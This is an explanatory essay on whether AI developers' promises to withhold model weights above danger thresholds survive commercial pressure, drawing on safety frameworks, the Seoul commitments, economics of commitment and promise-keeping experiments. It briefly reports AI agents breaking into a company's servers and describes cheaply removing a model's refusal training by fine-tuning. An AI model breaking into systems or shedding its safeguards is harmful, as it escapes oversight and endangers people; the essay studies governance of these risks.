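# Whether promises to withhold AI model weights above a danger threshold hold when tested

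## What a promise to withhold weights says, and what would count as a test

A weight-withholding commitment is an AI developer's promise not to publish a trained model's weights if the model proves too dangerous. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run or change the model. Companies began to publish promises of this general kind in late 2023, when no model was near the dangerous capabilities they described. Supporters think that was the right moment to agree on a line, because companies had to give up little to agree. Sceptics answer that a company can easily reword such a promise once keeping it would mean giving up a lot. The two sides disagree about what happens when a promise comes under pressure, and that depends on what the promise contains.

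### Weights, closed access and open release

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits its training material. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests). This is closed access, and it is how ChatGPT and Claude work. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from "open source", since many developers who call a release open withhold the training data and much of the code.

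A company that hosts its own model trains it to refuse harmful requests, runs separate programs to screen what users ask, and can close the accounts of people who misuse it. When someone finds a way round the safeguards, the company can change the model for every user at once. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned accounts after finding use that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the bans in part to Anthropic's control over a closed system.

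Most of these layers sit outside the weights, on the developer's machines. A person who downloads a model doesn't receive them, and the developer can't cut off that person's access by closing an account. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so it is included in the download, but users can reverse it with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes experiments in which one group undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another needed roughly a hundred examples. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally erode a model's refusals, and a corrected version helps only downstream developers who choose to adopt it.

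Licence terms are a weak substitute for technical control. Özcan and colleagues point to the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it. Nobody can take back released weights, since people can copy and redistribute them indefinitely. Even Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models' weights, writes in the opening summary of *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that "release is irreversible".

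A model may be safe enough to offer through an interface but not safe enough to publish. Suppose a model could give a novice real help in making a pathogen, but refusals and filters stop nearly every such request. The residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) may be small while the model stays behind the interface. Once the weights are public, it is close to the risk of the same model with no safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework, which sets out the company's thresholds and responses, reflects this difference. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, fine-tunes it as an attacker might if it plans to release the weights, and treats "releasing weights" as a change that can require a fresh assessment. These passages appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR updated it in December 2025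 to compare twelve companies' frameworks.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, argued in its submission to a US government consultation that later techniques may bring out abilities that nobody found before release. A developer that hosts its model can then restrict it, which is not possible once the weights are published. MIRI (2024) concluded that anyone who followed the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks at the time would have to keep the weights of sufficiently powerful models private, because the protections in those frameworks would not survive publication.

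Open and closed models differ only in degree in how well they resist misuse. Users also talk closed models out of refusing, and researchers have stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Weights can leak too, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. Withholding weights also has drawbacks for the public. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. Developers look for a threshold because a rule that kept every capable model private would be hard to defend.

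### The parts of the promise

A promise to withhold weights is one kind of if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. For open models he suggested a strict version, under which a model able to guide someone through making a weapon of mass destruction "cannot be released as an open model". He also thought some risks might justify tighter controls on a hosted model but not giving up the benefits of public weights.

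An invented example shows the parts. Alder, a fictional developer that normally publishes its weights, makes this promise:

> Before each release we will recruit people with basic biology training and give them harmless laboratory tasks as hard as making a known pathogen. If those using our model succeed at least twice as often as those using only a search engine, we will not publish the weights. The chief executive decides, on the advice of the chief scientist. The board may amend this policy and will publish its reasons.

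The threshold is the doubling, which measures uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone attempting harm compared with what they could do without it. The result depends heavily on the baseline, which for Alder is a search engine. Another common measure is marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Suppose a rival publishes an equally capable model a month before Alder's release. The uplift over a search engine would not change, but the marginal risk would fall to almost nothing. With the same test results, a developer whose rule uses uplift over a search engine must withhold its weights, while one whose rule uses marginal risk may publish them. In the framework that METR compared, OpenAI fixed its baseline for biological and chemical threats at the tools available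 in 2021, so the release of other AI models cannot change it.

Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build and release a real weapon, so developers use substitutes, usually question sets about biology, and most of these are much easier than the feared task. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, explained why this works only for a while. A model that fails an easy test is clearly below the threshold, however the threshold is interpreted. Once models pass the easy tests, the results show neither that they are safe nor that they are dangerous, and a vaguely worded threshold leaves developers "a lot of room for interpretation" in designing harder tests. He proposed attaching to each threshold the hardest test that anybody could practically run, and assuming that a model that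 passes it may well have the capability. Alder's laboratory trial is close to such a test, but it is slow and expensive, which gives Alder a reason to look for a cheaper one.

Alder promises not to publish the weights at all. Real promises can be less strict. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind could count the security around a model past a misuse threshold as adequate if, in its own judgement, the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks. That wording commits the company to weigh the benefits and risks, but not to withhold the weights. A promise may also include an escape clause, which lets the promiser relax the commitment in stated circumstances. The escape clause in Karnofsky's primer applies when a developer outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model.

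The promise also has to specify who decides and who may change the text. OpenAI's framework gave the final decision on deployment, including whether to accept residual risk, to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Anthropic's version 2.2 let the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, which the board approved in consultation with a separate trust. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own amendment. This is reasonable in a young field, where early thresholds may well prove badly placed, but it also means that the company under pressure can rewrite its own promise. Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities" in the long run, and he wanted regulation to follow.

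### What companies signed at Seoul

The promise with the most signatories is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each would assess its models' risks before deployment, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain what it would do when a model reached one. In the strongest sentence, signatories commit, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

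The companies kept considerable discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

The text mentions weights only as something to guard from theft and has no clause on publishing them. A promise about open release is only implied, because publishing weights is a way of deploying a model, and signatories must consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards work. A signatory that reasons this way has to assume that some users will remove the model's refusals, so it has to judge the model without them.

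The definition of "frontier AI" weakens the implication, because the commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, according to an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised in October. A company could therefore argue that the commitments don't cover the model it is about to publish, however dangerous that model would have looked a year earlier.

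The question is a live one for many of the signatories. At least six of the original sixteen have published weights:

- Meta, whose president of global affairs used the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release announcing the commitments, to mention the open release of Llama 3
- the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, whose chief executive declared in the same release that it was "committed to open source its large language models"
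- the French company Mistral AI
- xAI, Elon Musk's company, which had released the weights of Grok-1 before the summit
- Zhipu.ai of China, now known as Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 in August 2026
- OpenAI, which in August 2025 published its first open-weight language models since 2019.

At the end of 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still included three of these (Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) among the signatories without a safety framework. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

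### When a promise faces a test

A commitment is tested when a model reaches or comes near the threshold and the developer would lose something by withholding the weights. Near misses count because evaluations are imprecise, so a decision about a model just under the threshold depends on the developer's judgement nearly as much as a decision about one just over it.

Developers that make similar promises can differ in how much they lose by withholding weights. Businesses like open models because they can run them on their own machines, adapt them and usually pay less. Some developers publish weights so that other people's products will come to depend on their models. These developers would lose users and influence by withholding them. A company that sells access to a closed model benefits from withholding, since publishing the weights would give its product to competitors. The Manhattan Institute's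 *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a think-tank proposal for more American open releases, notes that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. These companies withhold weights whether or not a model is dangerous.

Keeping a promise to withhold a model is weak evidence that the promise binds a company if withholding is also profitable. Suppose an observer thinks a company's promise is equally likely to be binding or empty, and that a binding promise always leads the company to withhold a dangerous model. A company that sells closed access might withhold the model 95 per cent of the time even if its promise were empty, so seeing it withhold raises the observer's confidence that the promise binds from 50 per cent to about 51. A company that depends on open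 release for its business might withhold only 20 per cent of the time with an empty promise, so the same observation raises that confidence to about 83 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general, the less likely a company was to withhold without the promise, the stronger the evidence when it does.

A commitment can end in five ways. The table uses Alder again.

| Outcome | What the developer does | Alder's case |
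|---|---|---|
| Kept | Applies the text as written and withholds the weights | The trial shows a doubling, and Alder loses customers to an open rival |
| Revised before the test | Changes the text before having to apply it to a model | The board raises the line from twice to five times while the next model is in training |
| Reinterpreted at the test | Leaves the text alone and reads it, or the evidence, so that the promise does not apply | Alder decides that its volunteers had more than "basic" training, discards the trial and publishes |
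| Openly broken | Accepts that the promise applies and publishes anyway | Alder announces that competition leaves it no choice |
| Never triggered | Builds no model that reaches the line | Every model falls well short of a doubling |

The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. A revision can be an honest correction, and it can make a promise stricter, so whether it weakens the promise matters as much as when it was made. The timing is also hard to judge from outside, because developers see their own test results months before anybody else does. A revision that looks early may follow an internal finding that the next model is close to the threshold.

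Reinterpretation is the hardest outcome to prove because the promise's wording stays the same and the dispute is about the evidence. A numerical threshold makes reinterpretation harder to get away with. Alder would have to explain publicly why it threw out a trial, while a company that had promised only to withhold models offering "meaningful" help would have no such specific decision to justify.

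If the promise has an escape clause and the circumstances it describes really do arise, Alder can publish the weights without breaking its promise. But the developer usually judges for itself whether those circumstances have arisen, and a strained judgement amounts to reinterpreting the promise.

A promise that is never triggered may have had no effect, or it may have changed a developer's conduct before any model reached the danger threshold. If a developer removes dangerous biology from its training data to stay below the threshold, the promise has changed its conduct even though no model is withheld.

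## Why early agreement is easier, and why it may not bind

The arguments for agreeing on thresholds early and against trusting such agreements both depend on how the burden of a promise changes between when a company makes it and when the company has to act on it.

### Agreeing on a condition

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years and people who expect it in fifty years, or never, will not agree on how cautious companies should be today. Karnofsky argued in his Carnegie Endowment primer that they can still agree on what should happen if a particular danger appears. For example, both groups can support a commitment to put strong safeguards on any model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The first group expects it to force real precautions soon, while the second expects it to mean little more than some extra testing.

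He hoped the same approach would help with open models, where people had been arguing about whether publishing weights was good or bad in general. An if-then commitment narrows the question to which capabilities make publication too dangerous and how to test for them. He noted that representatives of Meta, then probably the best-known publisher of open models, had said some dangerous capabilities could make publishing irresponsible.

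Starting early also gives companies time to prepare. Safeguards that hold up against determined attackers may take years to build, and a company that has promised to have them ready must estimate when it will need them. Karnofsky quoted Anthropic as saying that its security and other teams had "to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Regulators benefit too, because they can see which tests and safeguards work before writing them into law. In September 2024 Karnofsky sketched a path from voluntary promises to industry standards and outside audits, and thought governments might be able to base regulation on the results in as little as about two years.

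One objection was that nobody knew enough to say where the thresholds should be. Karnofsky replied in his second paper that companies were not waiting for a consensus on costs and benefits before building more powerful models, so they shouldn't wait for one before committing to precautions. Researching every threshold, test and safeguard properly first could take years, and by then prevention might be much harder. He accepted that the early versions would be rough, and wrote in the primer that much of the testing done in 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A supporter of early thresholds therefore expects companies to revise them.

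Karnofsky worried more about uneven enforcement. If responsible developers keep their commitments while irresponsible ones ignore them, the least careful companies could take the lead as a result. He thought complete enforcement would be extremely hard to achieve, and that the same problem affects nearly every way of reducing AI risk other than racing ahead and hoping for the best. The problem grows over time as any given capability becomes cheaper to build and more developers can reach it.

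The escape clause was his partial remedy. He gave a short version of his own, which depends only on how close an outside developer is to a more capable model, and reproduced a longer one from METR. Under METR's version, the company must have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, and it must have exhausted the other ways of reducing the risk. It would then seek the US government's views, work with governments on limits for all developers, and tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was "no longer safe". A company can use the short version quietly, without making that embarrassing admission.

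Both versions concern building models, and their reasoning applies poorly to publishing weights. A careful company might argue that it has to keep building to stay ahead of a careless one, but publishing a dangerous model's weights would not keep it ahead, because the careless company could download them too. A company would have a better excuse if a rival had already released an equally dangerous open model, because withholding a second one would prevent less harm. Karnofsky did not expect companies to need the clause soon, because the next generation's most capable models seemed likely to come from a small number of developers, all of which had shown interest in if-then commitments.

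### The Windfall Clause

An earlier proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), applied the idea that a promise is easier to make while its trigger is remote. AI companies would sign a contract to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world economic output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of profits above that.

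In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, and its promise obliges it to pay about $488 billion a year. Suppose that in 2019 the company had a 1 per cent chance of ever earning that much, and that it discounts future money at 10 per cent a year. The promise then costs it about $649 million in 2019, only about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

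If the same calculation starts in 2060, with the profits already coming in, the same promise would cost the company about $4.9 trillion, roughly 7,500 times as much. Removing the 41-year wait multiplies the cost by about 75, and going from a 1 per cent chance to a certainty multiplies it by 100.

O'Keefe and his co-authors used this gap to show that American company directors could lawfully sign, because courts judge a corporate decision by how it looked at the time. Their paper compares the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for a small company, but in 2005 nobody knew what the options would be worth.

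A company that signs gets benefits straight away. In the longer report, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) listed goodwill among customers, an advantage in hiring, and less risk of hostile regulation. They cited a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than companies with a poor one. They also thought that people negotiate better terms before anybody is rich. While the stakes are low, the parties are more likely to settle procedures on the merits than out of self-interest, because nobody yet knows who will have to pay.

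This last argument is weaker for weight-withholding commitments. No company in 2019 could tell whether it would be the one to earn a windfall, but a company signing a safety framework in 2024 knew whether its business depended on publishing weights. Although it did not know when a model would reach the threshold, it had a good idea of how much it would lose by withholding that model's weights.

The 2020 report also acknowledges that a promise that is easy to make can cause trouble later, because firms will have strong reasons to look for loopholes once trillions of dollars are at stake. It therefore calls for small obligations that begin early, so that companies get used to paying and find it harder to claim later that they never meant to be bound. It also calls for the total to rise smoothly, because a sudden jump would give a company a clear motive to manoeuvre as it approached that point.

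A weight-withholding threshold creates an abrupt change in what a developer releases. Under its rule, Alder, the fictional developer, would publish the weights of a model that makes novices 1.9 times as successful but withhold them if the model makes novices twice as successful. This puts all the pressure on measurements near the threshold. Alder could soften this by adding intermediate steps, such as a three-month delay in publication at 1.5 times, which would also give it some practice at keeping a smaller promise.

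The Windfall Clause also differs from most company safety frameworks because it is a contract. The body that distributes the money is the other party, and it would have a legal claim if the company refused to pay. Usually nobody has such a claim when a company breaks a safety framework it published on its website.

Some modelling suggests that companies need not regret an early promise. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled firms racing to deploy transformative AI before it is safe. Firms gained from joining the clause, a promise to give away a share of the prize, under a wide range of conditions. They joined more often when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to leave even after learning how capable their rivals were. The result depends on firms believing that the others will pay, and a company that withholds its weights may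 be giving up most of the prize at once rather than a share of it. Even so, the model shows that an agreement can survive firms learning more about who is ahead, if it is still worth enough to them at that point.

### Why a good plan can stop looking good

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in economic work for which they shared the 2004 Nobel Prize. In their best-known example, a government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But everyone knows that once the houses are standing, it will make sense for the government to protect them. So people build, and the government builds the dams.

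Kydland and Prescott (1977) stressed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this can happen even when a government is honest and far-sighted. They assumed that everyone agreed on the goal and that the government took the whole future into account. The problem arises because people act on what they expect the government to do later, and they have already acted by the time it decides.

The mathematics is short. Let π₂ be the later policy, x₁ what people do at the start, x₂ what they do afterwards, and S the benefit to society. X₁ and X₂ are the functions that give people's choices. A government that could bind itself at the start would choose π₂ so that

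(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The last term, which begins with ∂X₁/∂π₂, measures how much the expected later policy changed what people did at the start. A government that chooses that policy when the time comes leaves this term out, because it can no longer change what people did.

A company promises to withhold model weights above a danger threshold because of how other people will respond. A researcher may take a job at the company, for example, or a minister may decide that a law can wait. By the time a model reaches the threshold and the company must decide whether to publish, it already has those benefits, so it needs other reasons to withhold the weights.

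Such promises sometimes hold. Kydland and Prescott's other example was patents. Once someone has invented something, everyone else would be better off if the government cancelled the patent and let anybody copy it. Governments still mostly honour patents, because the law protects the holder and because cancelling them would discourage future inventors. A company that expects to need the trust of staff and governments again has a similar reason to keep its word, provided it cares enough about the future and others can see what it did. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a game-theory paper that reviews research on commitment, gives the same two conditions, patience and accurate monitoring, drawing on work by David Kreps and Robert Wilson.

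Economists call a framework that fixes responses in advance a rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can set different responses for different situations. An if-then commitment is a rule of this kind. The case for a rule depends on the company being unable to abandon it when it becomes inconvenient, but a company that can amend its own framework keeps much of the discretion it appeared to give up.

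Thomas Schelling had explored how people escape this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He showed that people can gain by removing their own options, because others then trust them to do what they say. He imagined a kidnapper who regrets his crime and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to stay silent, but both know that once free he will have no reason to keep his word. Schelling's solution was for the victim to give the kidnapper a hold over him, for instance by confessing to a crime of his own, because the promise is believable only if breaking it would hurt the person who made it.

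Applied to AI, this advice means that a company that wants people to believe its promise should give somebody the power to punish it for breaking that promise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. That seems too strong, since reputation can also make a promise credible if the company is patient and others can observe what it does. Binding commitments can also be too rigid. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), irreversible commitments may leave no way back in a crisis. Karnofsky expected some early thresholds to be misplaced, and a company that had irrevocably bound itself to one of those would be stuck with it.

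### Promises as talk and as contracts

A company that publishes a safety framework with no penalty attached is engaging in what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can enforce. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who knows something a listener doesn't and wants the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth. They found that the speaker can still convey real information, but only in broad categories, which must become broader as the two sides' interests diverge.

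In the simplest form of their model, suppose an AI model's true safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the company would like the public to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. The public couldn't trust an exact score, because everyone would know that the company always adds a little. The most informative arrangement that can last has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". If the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the public learns nothing.

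Safety frameworks may use vague terms such as "meaningful" help partly because companies have no way to make more exact statements that others would trust, though a company may also use such terms to hide something.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin (1996) asked when cheap talk about one's future actions deserves belief. Their test is whether the speaker would want to carry out the plan once others believed it. Two friends who agree to meet at a station pass, because each now has a reason to go there. A company that promises to withhold a dangerous model usually fails, because if rivals believe the promise and hold back their own models, the company may have the market to itself by publishing anyway.

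A developer may, however, publish its weights mainly because it fears losing users to other open models. If it believed that the others would withhold their weights, it would lose much less by withholding its own, and each company's promise would make the others easier to keep. Early agreement among many companies makes most sense in this situation. Karnofsky's worry about companies outside the agreement also matters most here, because a single prominent company that publishes can revive the fear of losing users.

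Even a promise that courts can enforce has gaps, because no document can cover every situation. Oliver Hart and John Moore studied this problem in business contracts in 1988. When something unforeseen happens, the parties often renegotiate, and the result depends on their bargaining power at that moment. Both parties may also know what happened but be unable to prove it to a judge. A threshold based on "severe" harm or "basic" training leaves many such gaps.

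A company can fill the gaps in its voluntary safety framework by itself, which one party to a business deal cannot do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several kinds of AI governance, finds the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments weakly designed because the laboratories write the commitments, define the risks and choose the evaluation criteria. Safety also costs money, so when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face pressure to follow.

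Critics of the first frameworks also worried in 2023, though less about broken promises than about the impression the promises gave. Companies and their advisers had called the frameworks "responsible scaling policies", where "scaling" means building ever larger models. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c (2023) argued that they lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and allowed "overselling while underdelivering". He expected them to do harm by default, because policymakers who believed that companies had the risk under control would have less reason to act. He proposed calling them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and stating plainly in each one what it did not do.

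METR made the original public case for the policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an advocate who had helped refine the idea wrote that RSPs were no substitute for regulation. He thought they would still reduce risk by creating urgency about safeguards and by making a pause more likely if companies couldn't build the safeguards in time. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic employee defended them as a concrete first step and argued that campaigners for a pause in AI development had no coherent policy.

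Almost nobody in this debate believed that promises alone would hold indefinitely. Supporters thought governments would turn them into law, while critics feared governments would accept them in place of law.

### One promise in dollars

Suppose Alder is still deciding whether to make its promise. In this example, with invented figures, there is a 5 per cent chance that one of its models will reach the threshold, and withholding that model would lose Alder $2 billion. The expected cost of signing is therefore $100 million. If signing brings goodwill worth $150 million, Alder expects to come out $50 million ahead, so it signs.

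A few years later a model reaches the threshold. The company has already gained the goodwill from its promise, and *q* is now 100 per cent, so keeping the promise costs the full $2 billion. Breaking it openly would cost $0.5 billion in lost reputation. Reinterpreting it, perhaps by finding fault with the laboratory trial, would cost $0.2 billion, because outsiders could not be sure what had happened. A company that cares only about money will reinterpret the promise.

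A promise to withhold weights holds only if withholding costs less than the cheapest way to escape the promise. For Alder, that escape would cost $200 million, so it would keep its promise only if withholding cost less than that. Even if public anger made an open breach cost $1.5 billion, Alder's decision would be the same, because it wasn't planning an open breach.

In the example, a company that means to keep its promise expects to pay $100 million and signs because it gains $150 million. A company that already plans to reinterpret the promise expects to pay only 5 per cent of $200 million, or $10 million, so it has even more reason to sign. Since both sign, an observer cannot tell from a signature whether a company means to keep its promise.

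If the chance of reaching the threshold had been 30 per cent, the honest company would have faced an expected cost of $600 million and refused, while the other would have faced $60 million and signed. With these figures, honest companies sign only while *q* is below 7.5 per cent, and dishonest ones sign until it reaches 75 per cent. This gives supporters a good argument for early agreement, because waiting until the danger is near would drive away the companies that take a promise seriously. But since both kinds of company sign when *q* is low, an early signature is not good evidence that a company will keep its promise.

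The table shows how many billions of dollars Alder would lose by each course of action when a model reaches the threshold. The first row is the case above.

| Situation | Withhold | Break openly | Reinterpret | Cheapest for Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation only | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Reinterpret |
| A $3 billion fine, with a 40% chance that a court rejects Alder's reading | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | Reinterpret |
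| An outsider measures the threshold, no fine | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Publish either way |
| An outsider measures, and the fine applies with a 90% chance of rejection | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | Withhold |
| Selling hosted access recovers most of the loss | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Withhold |
| Withholding earns $1 billion more than publishing | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Withhold |

A legal penalty stops open breach at once, but Alder can still rely on its own reading of the threshold. The fine is enough on its own only if a court is more than 60 per cent likely to reject a strained reading. The penalty also affects whether Alder agrees in the first place. A promise that Alder must keep costs the full *q* × *V*, which Alder will accept when *q* is 5 per cent but not when it is 10 per cent. Companies may therefore agree to binding rules only while the threshold seems distant, which is a better argument for early agreement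 than any that relies on goodwill.

An outside evaluator removes Alder's easiest way out, which is to discard a trial in private. Without a penalty, though, the main effect is that everybody can see Alder publish the weights against the evidence. The evaluator's findings also leave some room for dispute. MIRI's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test can show that a model has at least a certain ability but cannot establish the most it could do. If novices succeed with the model, the evaluator has strong evidence that it is above the threshold. If they fail, the evaluator may not have found the best way to use it, and Alder can publish without contradicting anyone.

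The promise changes Alder's decision in only one of the last two rows. Where selling access recovers most of the loss from withholding, Alder gives up $150 million to avoid $200 million in reputational damage. Where withholding earns money, Alder would have withheld anyway. A company can also move between rows after signing, for instance by starting to sell access to models it used to give away.

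The model leaves out a good deal. Executives may care about a pandemic for reasons unrelated to the company's finances, and people do keep promises that nobody enforces, a behavior studied in experiments. So many employees might resign that $0.2 billion is far too low. In the other direction, $2 billion may also be too low, because an AI model good enough to reach the threshold is probably also the company's most valuable.

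The same calculation applies to revising the promise. Suppose Alder could quietly loosen its threshold beforehand for $50 million. At a 5 per cent chance, this isn't worth doing, because the expected cost of reinterpreting later is only $10 million. Once Alder's internal tests raise the estimated chance above 25 per cent, revising is cheaper. Such a company would leave its promise unchanged for years and then amend it shortly before it mattered.

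### What each view predicts

Both sides expect many companies to sign early and closed companies to keep withholding their weights, so neither fact helps to decide between them. Both also expect companies to revise their policies, but they disagree about the direction. If Karnofsky is right that companies are learning from practice, thresholds should become more exact as the science improves, tests should become harder, and outside checks more common. If the critics are right, thresholds should become looser or vaguer, and the changes should cluster around the time a company's models approach those thresholds. The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's rewritten policy was largely about which of these had happened.

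The most useful cases are those where a company that normally publishes its weights has a model at or near its threshold and no law requires it to withhold them. A supporter should expect at least some of these companies to give up real money by withholding the weights, delaying their release, or removing dangerous abilities before release. A sceptic should expect companies to release the weights, usually with an explanation of why the threshold did not apply. The sceptic should also expect few open breaches, because reinterpreting a threshold is less damaging to a company than openly breaking its promise. A record with no admitted violations would therefore be weak evidence that promises hold.

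Another test is how companies use the escape clauses. If the clauses work as METR intended, companies will seldom use them, and those that do will tell the authorities that they are going ahead with something unsafe. If the sceptical account is right, companies will use them without such admissions, or will add wider ones as competition increases.

Supporters also expect lawmakers to copy the better parts of the frameworks and attach penalties to them, while the 2023 critics expected the frameworks to reduce the pressure on lawmakers to act. The worked example illustrates a problem with laws that punish a company for departing from its own published text. The higher the penalty for breaking a clear promise, the more reason the company has to write an unclear one.

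## Promises and pledges outside AI

Alder, the invented company, drops its promise as soon as reinterpreting it costs less than keeping it. Real people often keep their promises even when nobody can catch or punish them for breaking them. Economists have measured this by paying volunteers to play games in which a player can make a promise and then profit by breaking it. Companies have a more mixed record of keeping voluntary pledges about pollution.

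### A promise nobody could check

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired 460 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each pair, player A could stay out of a deal, which gave both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die, which cut B's payment to $10 but gave A $12 unless the die came up one. A player A who received nothing therefore never learned whether B had kept the $14 or rolled a one.

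If both players cared only about money, B would always take the $14, and A would expect this and stay out. In some sessions, B could first write A a non-binding note. The share of Bs who rolled was 44 per cent without notes and 67 per cent with them. When the experimenters raised the payment for staying out to $7, which left A less to gain from trusting B, the shares were 25 per cent without notes and 49 per cent with them. Notes from A to B made no reliable difference.

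Of the 48 Bs who wrote that they would roll, 38 did (79 per cent). Of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing, 14 rolled (33 per cent). This gap overstates the effect of promising, because people who already meant to roll were probably more willing to say so. Comparing sessions with and without notes largely avoids this problem and still shows a difference of more than 20 percentage points each time.

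Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt. They suppose that B feels bad about leaving A with less than A expected. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average, so if B thinks A is τ confident that B will roll, taking the money disappoints A by 10τ dollars. Let γ stand for how much B minds each dollar of disappointment. B then rolls if

14 − 10γτ < 10, which means γτ > 0.4.

If B thinks A is 80 per cent confident, B will roll if γ is above 0.5. If B thinks A is only 40 per cent confident, γ has to be above 1. A promise works by raising A's confidence, and B knows this. In all five versions of the game, the Bs who rolled had given higher estimates of A's confidence than the Bs who took the money.

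*Why do people keep their promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested experimentally whether people keep promises out of guilt about disappointing others' expectations. Changes in what others expected could not account for the effect of promises, and people seemed to want to keep their word for its own sake. If AI developers do keep promises out of guilt about expectations, public doubt about a safety framework weakens its hold on the people who made it. Public doubt matters less if they simply dislike breaking their word, but careful wording may then let them feel that they have not broken it.

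*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a later repeat of the game under a double-blind procedure, meant to rule out concern about what an onlooker might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so reputation does not seem to explain the finding. But when Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, replaced the free notes with a ready-made promise that B could send or not send, people behaved much as they had with no messages. Signing a common text, as companies did at Seoul, looks more like sending the ready-made promise. A framework that a company writes for itself is closer to the free note, although it is addressed to the general public rather than to one person.

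This experiment is encouraging for promises that depend on a danger threshold nobody can locate exactly. Any B who didn't roll the die could let A blame bad luck for getting nothing, yet most of those who promised to roll did so. A developer with a vague threshold could similarly excuse a release by saying the model fell below it. But B gave up only $4 by rolling, and decided alone, in the same hour as making the promise. At a company, executives, lawyers and a board share the decision, and some of them may have joined after others made the promise.

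### Promises about larger sums

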